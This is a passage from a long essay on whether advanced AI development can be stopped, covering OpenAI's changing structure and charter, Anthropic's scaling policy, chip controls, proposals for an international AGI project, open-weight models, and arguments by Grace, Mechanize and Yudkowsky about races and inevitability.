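Regulation could also lower the risk. In the entry model with d at 1 point, the newcomer lowers the risk from 30% to 28.5%. A law that made the existing builder 2 points safer would lower it further, without adding a competitor. The premise that AI cannot be stopped gives no reason to dismiss such a law, because the law does not require anyone to stop. Amodei wants both a careful company and strict laws. A company at the frontier may know better than outsiders which rules would work, but it also has an interest in rules it can easily follow.

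People can also do safety research without building frontier models. As one reader of the 2008 essay pointed out, if one group learns to make AI safe and another learns to make it powerful, somebody may be able to combine the two. Legg objected that researchers without a concrete design to work on will miss important problems. This was a serious difficulty in 2008, when nobody had a powerful general AI to study. Researchers can now study open-weight models that are several months behind the frontier, and evaluators can examine newer ones inside the companies. The evaluators depend on the companies for access, and all of this research depends on somebody else having trained the models, but another frontier developer would add little to what researchers could learn.

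Other responses concern what people build and how they prepare. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, natezsharpe suggests moving investment into defensive systems and "tool AI", which does particular jobs without being generally intelligent. He rejects the premise that AI cannot be stopped and also wants a pause, but someone who accepts the premise could support the same investments, for example because they want hospitals, software companies and governments to be ready when AI arrives.

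Governments have alternatives to racing too. *Against Racing to AGI* proposes international cooperation, and perhaps carefully designed threats to deter rivals, instead of a race to build general AI. Its abstract also questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. If not, a country that came second would lose less than advocates of racing suppose, and countries would have less reason to cut precautions to win.

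## Organisations and states proposed as the builder

Anyone who accepts that somebody will build advanced AI, and that it matters who, has to name a builder and explain why the rest of the world should trust it. People have proposed a charity, a company with a safety mission, the democracies, and a single laboratory run by many countries. Others don't trust any builder enough and would rather give everyone access to AI.

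### A nonprofit laboratory

OpenAI's founders wanted a builder that did not seek profit and would not keep the result for itself. The one competitor they had in mind was DeepMind, the London laboratory Google had bought in 2014. In February 2016 Musk wrote that the laboratory was causing him extreme mental stress. He thought its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be really bad news if DeepMind won.

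*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that in June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it was not obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and the internet billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would receive shares in Y Combinator's start-ups, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. By November, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. These were sensible precautions against greed, but they relied on the judgement of a few rich men and did not limit how fast the laboratory could work.

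OpenAI's founders were in a hurry from the start. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the first recruits, he asked Musk to let him raise their pay, and each got another $100,000 a year the day after the launch. Altman had also been preparing a public letter about regulation, but he thought it best to get the laboratory going first.

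By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of compute. Greg Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that some people were willing to donate and many more wanted to invest. OpenAI says that Musk agreed to a for-profit company in 2017, then demanded a majority of the shares and initial control, and left when he did not get them. OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing it, but emails from the time support much of it. In one, written while OpenAI was still purely a charity, Sutskever and Brockman admit that they had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions.

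In the same January email, Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool. To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI must try its best to remain a nonprofit and must not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI turned the second idea into a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

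OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and to help that rival instead. This was a clever response to the danger that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled, in which teams cut their precautions because they mind losing. A laboratory that would gladly join the winner has no reason to cut them. But OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival qualified as safety-conscious and close enough to AGI. The charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not be enough. This requires keeping up with its rivals, which makes it hard to step aside for one of them.

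In 2019 OpenAI set up a company under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts the cap at 100 times the original stake, with any further profit going to the nonprofit. OpenAI's 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the cap and the charter's promise as ways of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI wrote that the cap removed a motive to chase unlimited profit and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

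In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not stop his employees from rebuilding the company elsewhere.

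OpenAI restructured again in October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and abolished the cap. The business became a public benefit corporation, which may weigh a public purpose against profit. Employees and investors other than Microsoft now own around 47% of it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. But Transformer notes that members of both boards largely defer to Altman and that the two boards are almost identical. The exception is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who sits only on the Foundation's board and chairs its Safety and Security Committee.

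That committee may be the most important safeguard left. Not For Private Gain campaigned against the restructuring, and its *Sept 2026 update* (2026) calls the result a major loss for the public but accepts that the nonprofit kept a critical responsibility. The committee can supposedly halt the release of a model, and its members must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide. This is close to the board consent that Altman planned in 2015. The committee's value as a safeguard depends on whether it would withstand the kind of pressure that defeated the board in 2023.

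OpenAI has also changed its mission statement. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the versions in the company's annual filings and found that in 2024 OpenAI cut the statement to a single sentence that doesn't mention safety. This matters less than the loss of the cap, since a company can be careful without mentioning safety in its mission statement. In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) still promises safe systems and alignment research. He also expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further.

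He does not repeat the promise to stop competing. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes slightly too far, because the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. But investors who had bought shares in a company valued at $852 billion would object strongly if it gave up the race to help a competitor. OpenAI also needs more of their money. When it filed preliminary papers for a stock market flotation in June, an analyst quoted by O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, said it had few other places to find the capital it needed.

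### Musk's lawsuits

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for breaking its promise to remain a nonprofit. He demanded up to $134 billion and the removal of Altman and Brockman. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations had been unconditional and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a jury in Oakland, California, found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original structure. They were to skip that question on the verdict form if they found the claims out of time. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it two days later.

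Musk said he would appeal. He ordinarily cannot do so until the whole case is over, so he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a review of the case by Chinese lawyers available in October, she had not granted one and he had not filed a notice of appeal. In the remaining claims, which concern competition, Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by restricting what OpenAI's investors could fund and by making exclusive deals for technology and computing. OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reported that in July the judge appointed David Proctor, a retired federal judge, to mediate. If mediation fails, Proctor will help her manage the rest of the case.

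Musk's companies have also sued OpenAI in Texas over the integration of ChatGPT into Apple's iPhones, which they say unfairly excludes his chatbot, Grok. Apple settled in September on secret terms. According to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026), the claims against OpenAI will go to trial on 15 March 2027, unless the judge accepts OpenAI's argument that the integration is not exclusive and decides the case without a trial. The trial is expected to last three or four days.

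No court has ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose. People who set up a charity to build AI still don't know how far the law would make their successors keep the original promise. OpenAI's founders had feared that Google would have no competition in AI, but in June Judge Gonzalez Rogers doubted that the remaining claims could succeed, because competition was so fierce.

### A safety-minded company

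Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with money from investors. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that AI might soon transform the world and that nobody knew how to make very powerful systems reliably safe. It expected some dangers, and some of the methods for dealing with them, to appear only in large models. It concluded that safety researchers needed access to such models, which were expensive to train, and that a company could pay for them by selling AI.

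OpenAI used much the same reasoning when it wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. Anthropic differed in claiming to take safety research more seriously. It also said that if making AI safe turned out to be nearly impossible, it would gather the evidence and warn the world, so that the world could try to prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. That plan conflicts with the premise that AI development can't be stopped, because the warning would be useful only if people could still stop.

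Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it created a trust, whose members own no shares in the company, to elect a majority of its directors. Its most specific safeguard was the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which set out security and safety measures for each level of dangerous capability. If a model was about to reach a level before those measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training until they were. The policy was also part of what Amodei calls the race to the top, since rivals might adopt something similar.

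Anthropic's early conduct gives some support to its claims. It had trained the first version of its model, Claude, by spring 2022, but chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, saying that Claude was now closer to what the public already had. This is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to wait, but waiting achieved little once another company went ahead.

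In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told Time that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors were racing ahead. In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and plans for improving safety.

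The winning team in *Racing to the Precipice* takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, and the new policy closely matches that behaviour. Anthropic can reasonably argue that if it had stopped alone, less careful companies would have carried on and it would have lost its influence over them, but that was equally true when it made the pledge in 2023. The pledge was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when it became hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it as that time approached.

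Anthropic still showed some restraint. It delayed training for six weeks in November, though no pledge required it to. In February it had also accepted serious consequences for refusing to give the Trump administration unrestricted use of its AI for military purposes. The administration labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. On 28 February OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Department of War, Desmarais reports, and some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude. The government still got an AI supplier, as people who say that somebody else will always do it would predict. How much Anthropic's refusal changed depends on whether OpenAI agreed to the terms that Anthropic had refused.

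### Democracies ahead of dictatorships

In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed. Brockman replied with a three-stage path for OpenAI: a nonprofit until the end of the year, a for-profit company from 2018, and then a government project, with question marks for the date.

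In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei makes the fullest case for one group of states, the democracies, to lead in building AI. He calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, untenable. He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company did not build it, others would do so almost as fast. If all the democracies stopped, he adds, authoritarian countries would keep going. He thinks it is more realistic to deny those countries advanced chips and the machines for making them, which would delay them by a few years and give the democracies time to build AI more carefully.

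Amodei's criterion is political accountability. Voters and courts can restrain a democratic government that has powerful AI, while nobody inside a dictatorship can easily restrain its rulers. He accepts that democracies and AI companies, including his own, might also abuse AI. He wants firm limits on using it for mass surveillance and propaganda at home. But those limits would have to hold while AI was making the government, or a company, far more powerful than the people meant to restrain it. Katzke and Futerman thought this shift in power could end democracy in the country that won the race.

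The time gained from chip controls would also be hard to use for safety work, because Amodei estimates that the American developers are closer to one another than to China. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of China. If the leader spends six months on extra safety work, it stays ahead of China but falls four months behind its American rival. A lead over China therefore does little for safety unless the American companies slow down together, as Amodei proposed eight months after the essay.

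Chinese officials object to the whole plan. They regard chip controls as an attempt to contain their country and see no reason why one group of states should decide who gets the technology. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, the premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. China has an interest in saying this, since it would gain from easier access to chips. But Americans would probably object in similar terms if China controlled the supply of chips and promised to use its lead carefully.

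The objection matters even to someone who wants democracies to win. The controls have probably slowed Chinese companies, but they also encourage China to make its own chips. If it succeeds, the democracies will lose both the delay and the easiest way to monitor Chinese AI. Amodei's plan makes more sense if powerful AI arrives within the few years that the controls might work than if it takes decades.

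### One international project

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution permitted to develop advanced AI. Member countries would ban all other advanced AI development. MAGIC would be highly secure, focus on safety and share the benefits among its members. Companies could still make AI for narrow uses.

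A single international project would have no competitors, so it would not need to cut its precautions to win. A country that gave up its own project would still receive a share of the result, so it would have less reason to cheat than under a plain ban. Many governments would also have to agree on how to use the AI, which would make it harder for any one of them to seize control.

But MAGIC does not solve the problem for anyone who believes that AI cannot be stopped, because its member states would have to stop everyone else. That would require nearly all the inspections and limits on chips in the treaty that Scher and colleagues later drafted. Hausenloy and his co-authors did not try to show that such a ban was politically feasible. The member states would also have to settle who appoints the staff, who can halt a training run, and what happens if a powerful member leaves and takes its scientists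 with it. A treaty under which nobody builds superintelligence avoids these questions.

In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought examined a smaller version of the idea, merging all Western AGI projects into one. They were unsure whether this would make a race with China better or worse. A merged project might have a bigger lead and better security, but it might also alarm China and attract more determined spies. They objected mainly that it would concentrate power. Several competing projects can check one another, and outsiders can compare them, whereas whoever controlled a single project would have no equal. They concluded that centralisation would probably be a mistake.

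The objection is weaker against a project that China also helps to run, because the members would watch one another. But their leaders could still agree on something the rest of humanity would hate. Nobody has tested either view, because governments have not created anything like MAGIC. The nearest precedent, the Baruch Plan for atomic energy, failed.

### Many builders with open models

The "Open" in OpenAI suggested a way to avoid relying on a trustworthy builder. In March 2016 a fact checker for Wired asked whether OpenAI thought that giving the best AI to as many people as possible was the best defence against a dangerous AI in private hands. Brockman wrote in a draft reply, which he showed to Musk, that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. He added that OpenAI did not claim to have all the answers.

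On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email warning that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and might well increase the danger to the world. The published copy redacts the sender's name, but readers have generally taken him to be Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis had a commercial reason to dislike a rival that gave its work away, but the email relied on an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, whose argument others could check.

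Sutskever summarised the essay for his colleagues within an hour of Musk forwarding it. In his summary, if AI at some point improves very suddenly, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything lets an unscrupulous person with enough hardware skip the safety work and build the unsafe one. Sutskever did not dispute this, and replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. He said "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, at least for recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

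Three weeks after the launch, OpenAI's leaders privately agreed that its openness should be temporary. They partly disclosed this. Brockman wrote in a draft for Wired that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, and OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it expected to publish less in future. But anyone who joined because of the name might reasonably have expected the openness to last.

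Brockman's argument depends on the agents having similar capabilities. Publishing a model gives everyone the same weights but not the same number of chips, and a person who can run one copy cannot do much to restrain a company that can run a million. The argument also depends on defence being about as easy as attack. Altman himself gave a counterexample in April 2026, when he wrote that AI might make it easier to create a new pathogen and that society would need defences that work against any pathogen. Giving everyone a good AI would not by itself provide those defences.

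Events have not settled the dispute. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, and Altman now says the worry was misplaced. The episode shows that a developer can be too cautious about a weak model, but it is little evidence about a strong one. Companies have since released far more capable open-weight models without causing a catastrophe. But nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are released, so the first serious mistake might be permanent.

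OpenAI has not released the weights of its best models, though Altman still speaks of decentralisation. According to Desmarais, he wrote in the spring of 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" which makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. He mostly means letting people use OpenAI's models. That spreads the benefits widely, as Sutskever wanted, but it leaves power concentrated, because OpenAI can still change a model, raise the price or cut off a customer.

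### How the safer builders have done

Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, four leading American developers, each had at least one founder who hoped to make AI safer than others would. Shane Legg explained his reasons to Yudkowsky before co-founding DeepMind. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI because they distrusted DeepMind. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and Musk started xAI in 2023 because he had come to distrust OpenAI too. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence.

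Each of these newcomers could have been right about its predecessor without making the world safer. Suppose that the first company has a 30% risk of causing a catastrophe, that each of three later companies is 2 points safer than the one before, and that each arrival adds 1 point to everyone's risk by intensifying the race. If all four are equally likely to win, their average risk before counting the effect of competition is 27%. The three arrivals add 3 points, which brings the total to 30%, the same as when the first company was alone.

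Anthropic's rivals have copied some of its safety practices. Within eight months of Anthropic's scaling policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both published similar frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write one. Governments and researchers were also pressing for such policies, so Anthropic was not solely responsible, but it had given the others a model to follow.

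The companies also copied one another's exceptions. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's revision ten months later also made its promises depend on what competitors did. By then OpenAI had removed its cap on profits, and its lawyers soon told a jury that competition had made the restructuring necessary. Commitments that put a company at little disadvantage in a race, such as testing models and publishing reports, have lasted best, while those that could have made it lose, such as stopping for a rival or pausing alone, have mostly weakened or disappeared.

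Defenders reply that these companies should be compared with whoever would have led in their place. Without Anthropic, the frontier might belong to companies that spend less on safety and never delay a training run. This is plausible, because in 2026 Anthropic persuaded other companies' leaders to endorse pacing, and it is hard to think of another developer that would have tried.

The same defence is less convincing for OpenAI. Its founders feared Google, which had built a conversational model called LaMDA by 2021 but held it back from the public, partly because it worried about harmful answers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google rushed out its own chatbot and merged its two AI laboratories. In this case Google was the more cautious company, and OpenAI made it hurry. Google might have hurried later anyway, perhaps to keep up with a Chinese company.

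Nobody can rerun history without OpenAI or Anthropic to find out whether founding them reduced the risk from AI. Anthropic's founders might have made OpenAI more careful by staying there. Many researchers have worked at several of these companies, so it is hard to tell which practices come from a company and which its employees would have brought anywhere. The companies also react to one another, and a rival's caution may be a response to Anthropic's. Above all, the catastrophe the founders wanted to prevent has not happened, so a company that cut the risk from 30% to 20% would so far have the same record as one that raised it to 40%.

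## Whether belief in inevitability makes itself true

Altman told Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop AI, and within seven months he had helped found OpenAI. The laboratory made AI harder to stop by attracting researchers and investors to the field and pushing Google to move faster. Critics of the view that AI can't be stopped see a pattern in which people who assert it help make it true.

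People who think a halt to AI development is hopeless won't campaign for one. Legislators who agree won't draft a law, and diplomats won't pursue a treaty. Some of the people who worry most about AI start AI companies or join them. Rivals see that even the worried are building, conclude that nobody will hold back, and speed up. Observers then see a race that hardly anyone is trying to stop, which seems to confirm that a halt is hopeless.

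In an assurance game, a change in expectations is enough to start a race. Suppose the two developers both put the risk of disaster at 20%, so that each should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 44% chance that the other will. If both put that chance at 50%, neither races. If a respected expert then persuades them that restraint is hopeless, and their estimates drop to 40%, both race, although the technology, the profits and the danger haven't changed. The expert's claim was false when he made it and became true because the developers believed him. But if both had put the risk of disaster at 5%, they would have raced whatever they expected of each other, and his claim would have been true from the start. The objection therefore works only if developers think the risk is high enough that their decision depends on what they expect the other to do.

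People can come to believe again that AI development can be stopped, but years of inaction may make stopping it permanently harder. A government that thinks a treaty is impossible has little reason to record where chips are or to pay for research on monitoring them. Meanwhile, chips spread and algorithms improve, and Barnett's ratings suggest that neither would be easy to undo. If the government changed its mind ten years later, a halt might really have become infeasible.

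### Giving up before trying

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts accuses her own field of this kind of defeatism (Grace, 2022). She writes that people worried about AI spent about fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence and found it too hard. When others suggested not building the dangerous kind, they replied that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and dropped the subject. She thinks they applied a double standard, since they responded to a huge technical obstacle by trying harder but treated a huge political one as a reason not to start.

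Grace also suspects them of treating small effects as no effect. If a delay can't last forever, they treat it as no delay, and if a regulation would miss some projects, they treat it as worthless. She admits that her suspicion may be unfair. But getting from "nobody can stop AI permanently" to "there is no point in slowing it down" requires a step like this, and Yudkowsky took roughly that step in 2001, when he accepted that a ban might delay AI by a few years.

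Grace thinks people picture coordination too narrowly, as a world treaty that everyone is always tempted to break. Hardly anyone eats sand, even though no treaty forbids it, because people know it would be bad for them. If superintelligence would probably kill whoever built it, spreading that information might persuade most people not to build it. Custom can also restrain people. Plenty of people think Victorian clothes are more handsome than modern ones but don't wear them to work because it would look odd.

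These comparisons better explain how most companies might come to avoid superintelligence than how all of them would. Eating sand is unprofitable and harms only the person who eats it. Early steps toward superintelligence could earn a developer billions, and one developer who disbelieves the warning may be enough to harm everyone. Grace accepts that somebody would still have to deal with irrational people and people with unusual values.

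Grace also disputes that a developer should race just because its rival is racing. In one of her examples, the rival puts all its effort into speed and none into safety. A developer that did the same would have an even chance of winning, while one that worked only on safety would certainly lose. But half the benefit of that safety work would reach the rival, so the winner's AI would be halfway to full safety. On Grace's figures, this is worth more than the lost chance of winning, even though the rival might make worse use of its AI. She doesn't think the model is very good and uses it only to show that intuitions about races are unreliable. Its most generous assumption is that a rival with no interest in safety would use another developer's safety research.

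Grace guessed, with little evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would bring about a decent slowdown. The autumn of 2026 was a partial test of this. Several of those leaders endorsed pacing, and by early December this had produced a six-week delay in training at Anthropic and a slowdown of unknown size at OpenAI. This is evidence that competition does not make all restraint impossible, though the result is small given how much the leaders agreed.

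### Talking about a race

The most common reason for calling AI unstoppable is that China is racing to build it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) worried that talking about a race, as well as being in one, could lead developers and governments to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. They accepted that the talk reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. But they wanted people to look for ways of describing AI that would encourage collaboration.

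Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI risk at Cambridge, later went much further. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he concluded that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. They add that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story becomes widely accepted.

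Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI, set out some of the evidence in The Wire China in 2025. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close. Its leaders had not made AGI a national priority and wanted businesses to adopt AI to grow the economy. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, and thought the real race to AGI was between American companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, adds that China's main plan for AI does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would require.

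This is good evidence about official policy but weaker evidence about what Chinese companies will do, because the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Even if China is not racing to build superintelligence, Chinese companies that simply carried on would overtake an American industry that stopped for good. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is therefore a better reason to think China might agree to a joint halt than to think the United States could safely stop alone.

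There is some direct evidence that talk of a race makes restraint harder. *Against Racing to AGI* recounts that in 2024 an official commission on relations with China advised Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The next summer, the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. One remark at one meeting proves little, but it describes how one government's talk of a race can weaken people who want a rival government to be careful.

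Grace points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from restraining its AI companies, China could reduce the danger by proposing that both countries slow down, and the United States would accept. The same is true with the countries reversed. People tend to miss this opportunity when they talk of a race. When either government complains that the other would never agree to slow down, it implies that it would agree if the other did, provided that the complaint is sincere.

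### Who gains from the belief

It often isn't clear that the complaint is sincere. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". California's governor vetoed the bill, but his main objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost, so the warning may not have been decisive.

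Companies that profit from AI benefit when people think nobody can stop its development. Regulators are less inclined to try, investors feel safer, and employees with doubts can tell themselves that resigning would change nothing. But the belief may still be true, just as a drug may work even though its maker profits when doctors believe it does.

A speaker's motive should affect how much weight people give to his word. If a chief executive would call AI unstoppable whether or not it was, his saying so is no evidence that it is, and listeners have to judge his reasons instead. Anyone can examine those reasons, and Vinge, who had no AI company to promote, gave most of them in 1993. Critics have interests too. Campaigners for a halt need donors to believe that one is possible, and Transformer itself discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic.

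Karpf, who studies how technology executives write about the future, thinks Amodei probably means what he says. Karpf is more interested in why the head of an AI company should set the pace at all. In September 2026, Karpf pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public, and that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic.

Karpf's best example is the plan for outside evaluators, for which Amodei cited regulators inside banks as a precedent. Banks accept those regulators because the government requires them to and can impose enormous fines. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills, working alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay, would eventually apply for a job there. Evaluators would hardly be independent if the company's own backers paid them as much as its staff.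 He expects them to end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the fraudulent energy company Enron, than like bank regulators.

He also accused Amodei of wanting the industry to regulate itself. That was harsh in September, and it has been harder to defend since November, when Amodei proposed binding laws. But Karpf's question also bears on the premise that AI can't be stopped. If everyone accepts that premise, the only decisions left are about how to build AI, and the builders are best placed to make them. A legislature that thought it could stop AI would at least have to decide whether to do so.

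### The case that the prediction is simply true

Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, has published an unusually frank defence of inevitability. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), its founders, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in the way, but the water will reach the valley floor. (Matthew Barnett is not the Barnett who helped to draft MIRI's treaty.)

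The founders of Mechanize argue that inventions arrive soon after they become possible, whoever is working on them. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for almost the same telephone. In 1886 an American and a Frenchman independently discovered the process that smelters still use to make aluminium. The Aztecs and the Spanish both developed irrigation, currency and bureaucracy before they met. The founders also estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available in about 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

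These examples show that stopping one inventor achieves little. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when governments try to stop all of them, since nobody tried to ban the telephone. Inventions can also take years to arrive even when demand for them is high. Grace points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

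Mechanize's founders are more persuasive about bans that governments did try. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers but could not contain Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The founders conclude that a ban will fail whenever a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages and has no good substitute. Printed texts and machine designs are easy to copy and carry, so these examples are better precedents for algorithms and model weights than for data centres.

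Barnett and colleagues also concede that people may be able to delay or regulate such a technology, and that human cloning looks like an exception so far, though they think one generation is too short a test. Someone who wants a few decades for safety research could accept all of this. They mainly dispute whether a delay would be good. They expect full automation to bring longer lives and great wealth, and think people should hurry it along. *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'* quotes Besiroglu as wanting a fully automated economy "as fast as possible". The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize, which would have no need to hire them if full automation would arrive at the same time regardless.

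The essay barely discusses the possibility that people lose control of AI. If superintelligence would kill whoever built it, building it offers no advantage, which makes it more like Grace's sand than the printing press. Mechanize's prediction could still come true, because builders only have to believe that they will stay in control.

A more cautious defence is that false hope also does harm. In the two-developer game, a developer that wrongly trusts its rival to hold back does worse than one that races. If a movement uses up its money and goodwill on a ban that never passes, it has less left for safety rules and defences. If companies keep buying chips during a pause that later collapses, AI may improve very suddenly once they use those chips.

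Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Grace quotes, thought that regulation to slow AGI research would fail because everyone likes new technology, and that the attempt would also make AI researchers regard safety researchers as enemies. Grace answered that many AI researchers were worried themselves. In a survey she cites, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5% to 10%. In 2026, employees of AI companies wrote a letter in favour of pacing, which supports her view more than his. But a halt would require much more of them than pacing, and Byrnes might still be right about a halt.

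These drawbacks are a reason to estimate the chance of a halt honestly, but they don't justify calling it zero when it is 10%.

### What Yudkowsky changed his mind about

Yudkowsky has argued both sides of this question. In 2001 he dismissed relinquishment and wanted to build a friendly AI early instead. In 2023 he demanded that the whole world stop developing advanced AI. He might have changed his mind about how feasible a ban was, how dangerous AI was, or what else people could do.

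His view of the danger changed first, when he realised in 2002 that his early plan would have been disastrous. He then spent years trying to work out how to build a safe AI, but by 2022 he no longer expected anyone to succeed in time. That April he announced, under the title "Death With Dignity", that his institute's new strategy was to improve humanity's very poor odds by whatever small amount it could.

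But he didn't call for a ban. In passages that Grace reproduces, he wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He added that people couldn't just decide not to build AGI, because the chips were everywhere and researchers kept publishing better algorithms. If all the powerful developers held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software halted worldwide.

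In March 2023, in Time magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for much of what he had described the year before as the exception. He wanted governments to shut down every large training run and limit how much compute anyone could use, including militaries. Governments would lower the limit as algorithms improved, and would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He did not sign that month's open letter calling for a six-month pause, because he thought it asked for too little. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argued at length for a worldwide ban.

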